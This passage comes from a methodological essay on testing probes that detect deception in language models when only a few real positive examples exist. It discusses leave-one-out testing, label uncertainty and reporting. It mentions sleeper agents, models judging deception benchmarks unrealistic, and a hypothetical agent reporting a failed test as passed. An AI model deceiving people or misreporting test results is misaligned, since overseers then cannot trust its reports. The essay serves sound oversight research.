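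Leave-one-out testing avoids most of this loss. With ten positives, the developer trains ten probes, each on a different set of nine, and tests each probe on the positive it didn't see. The final probe can then use all ten. The test has three steps:

1. Set aside some negatives that no probe trains on.
2. For each of the ten probes, set the threshold so that it flags 1 percent of those negatives.
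3. Count how many of the ten probes flag their held-out positive.

A test should compare each positive only with negatives scored by the same probe. Pooling the scores from all the training rounds to calculate a single AUROC is common, but *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that this can give badly misleading results.

A classifier that ignores the text and outputs the share of positives in its training data should have an AUROC of 0.5, but testing it by leaving out one example at a time gives an AUROC of 0. With ten positives and 3,000 negatives, it outputs 9/3,009 when a positive is left out and 10/3,009 when a negative is left out, so every held-out positive scores below every held-out negative. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers are also affected, with AUROCs consistently below 0.5.

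The ten probes share most of their training data, so their results aren't independent. An exact interval for the number of positives caught is therefore only a rough guide.

Another option is to split the positives at random many times. There are 252 ways to choose five training positives from ten, and the spread of results over many splits shows how much the probe depends on which examples it gets. But every split reuses the same ten positives, so running more splits makes the average more stable without adding information about new cases. A standard error that shrinks with the number of splits is therefore misleading.

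Papers also use "seeds" to mean different things. Tyagi and Heimersheim's ten seeds shuffled the division of the data, so their results reflect the luck of getting a good or bad set of positives. McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe three times on the same generated data, so their error bars cover only the randomness of training. The test set adds further uncertainty, which can be large. Their smallest test set has 86 conversations, half of them positive. If a probe caught 18 of those 43 positives, the Wilson interval for its recall would be 28 to 57 percent.

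Choosing the settings that do best on the held-out positives makes the result too optimistic, as in the earlier example of 40 useless probes. The developer can avoid this by fixing the settings in advance or by repeating the whole selection within each training round, using only that round's nine positives. Generated examples can also leak information about the held-out positive, so the developer has to exclude from training any text that a language model generated from it.

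Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that experts could study the few available positives and how the probe responds to them, then choose its settings by hand. This may produce a better probe, but those positives can no longer provide an independent test. New positives provide the cleanest test if a developer freezes the probe and records its score on each one before adding it to the training data. They must come from a source other than the probe's own alarms, such as user reports or random checks, because otherwise the test can't include any that the probe missed.

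### Near-copies and generated positives

If ten positives come from two incidents, leaving out one excerpt at a time keeps other excerpts from the same incident in the training data. The probe can then flag the held-out excerpt based on details of the incident, so the developer should leave out a whole incident at a time.

The interval for recall also has to reflect how similar the positives are. A standard correction divides the number of examples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of examples per incident and ρ is the correlation between results within an incident. With two incidents of five excerpts each and a correlation of 0.8, the ten excerpts are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones. Catching two independent positives out of two would only show that recall is above 16 percent.

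This correction is unreliable with so few incidents. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated test questions that came in related groups, standard errors adjusted for the grouping still gave poor intervals on small test sets. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate produced intervals with the right coverage at every size they tested.

If a language model writes 1,000 test positives and the probe catches 950, the confidence interval for recall is about three percentage points wide, but it applies only to that model's writing. The generated positives may be more obvious than real cases, even if the training positives came from another source. They can reveal a kind of behaviour that the probe misses, but the developer shouldn't count them as real positives.

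### When the labels themselves are uncertain

A confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the test labels, and labels for deception are often doubtful. Suppose three of ten transcripts labeled "deceptive" are harmless role-play. One probe flags all seven real cases and none of the role-play. Another flags four of the real cases and all three role-plays. Both have a measured recall of 70 percent, but their true recalls are 100 and 57 percent.

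Smith and colleagues found evidence that models may treat common deception tests as unrealistic. They asked several Google models whether the system prompts in MASK were likely to occur in real use. Most of the models judged most groups of MASK prompts to be much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer. This doesn't prove that the models treat the scenarios as fiction, because the question itself may have prompted a judgment they wouldn't otherwise have made.

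Simple labelling rules can also fail. In one test, researchers told a model that a correct answer to a biology question would help the user build a weapon, and counted a wrong answer as deceptive if the model could otherwise answer correctly. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think the model probably wasn't trying to deceive anyone. It may have been trying to refuse while following the instruction to answer with a single letter.

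They also distinguish strategic deception from a conditioned response. A dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can change what the owner seems to believe and see whether the dog changes its behaviour. A developer can run the same test on a model by varying the prompt. Anthropic's sleeper agents may also have been giving a conditioned response, so the probe that detected them might not detect a model that deceives strategically.

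Researchers have proposed several ways to get firmer labels, but Smith and colleagues find problems with each:

- A developer can test for statements that the model believes to be false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, but still has to establish what the model believes.
- A developer can fine-tune a model on invented documents that present a false claim as true, then have the model lie about it. Such training sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. If the model also learns to hide the belief, the developer can't check it simply by asking.
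- A developer can study agents, whose actions may contradict what they say. This provides better evidence of what the agent believes, but real transcripts have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a probe trained on simpler lies might detect strategic deception, but they argue that nobody can currently test this. They also argue that a developer would need evidence that the probe works before taking a costly step, like pausing a deployment, because of its result.

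A developer can record how strong the evidence is for each positive example and report results on the strongest cases separately. Suppose an agent's log shows that it saw a test fail and then reported that the test had passed. The agent made a false report, but whether it was strategically deceptive may be uncertain, so it may be better to test the probe against the label "false report" than "strategic deception".

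### What to report

The table uses invented results to show what a developer could report about a probe with ten real positives. All the recall figures use the same threshold.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and origin of positives | 10 excerpts from 4 incidents, plus 20 generated texts used only for training |
| Strength of the labels | Logs confirm 7; reviewers judged 3 from the text alone |
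| How the settings were chosen | Fixed in advance |
| Recall, leaving out one incident at a time | 8 of 10; exact interval 44–97% if the excerpts were independent, wider otherwise |
| Recall by kind | Hidden test failures: 7 of 7; false claims to users: 1 of 3 |
| False positives | 0 of 3,000 ordinary conversations; 12 of 200 near misses |
| Text-only baseline | A word classifier caught 6 of 10 with the same training and test texts |
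| Expected alarms | Up to 1,000 false alarms per million ordinary conversations, plus about 60 per 1,000 near misses |

The results by kind suggest, but don't establish, that the probe is worse at detecting false claims to users. If both kinds were equally easy to detect and the excerpts were independent, both misses would fall among the three positives of that kind about 7 percent of the time. The probe also beat the word classifier by only two excerpts, which could easily be luck.
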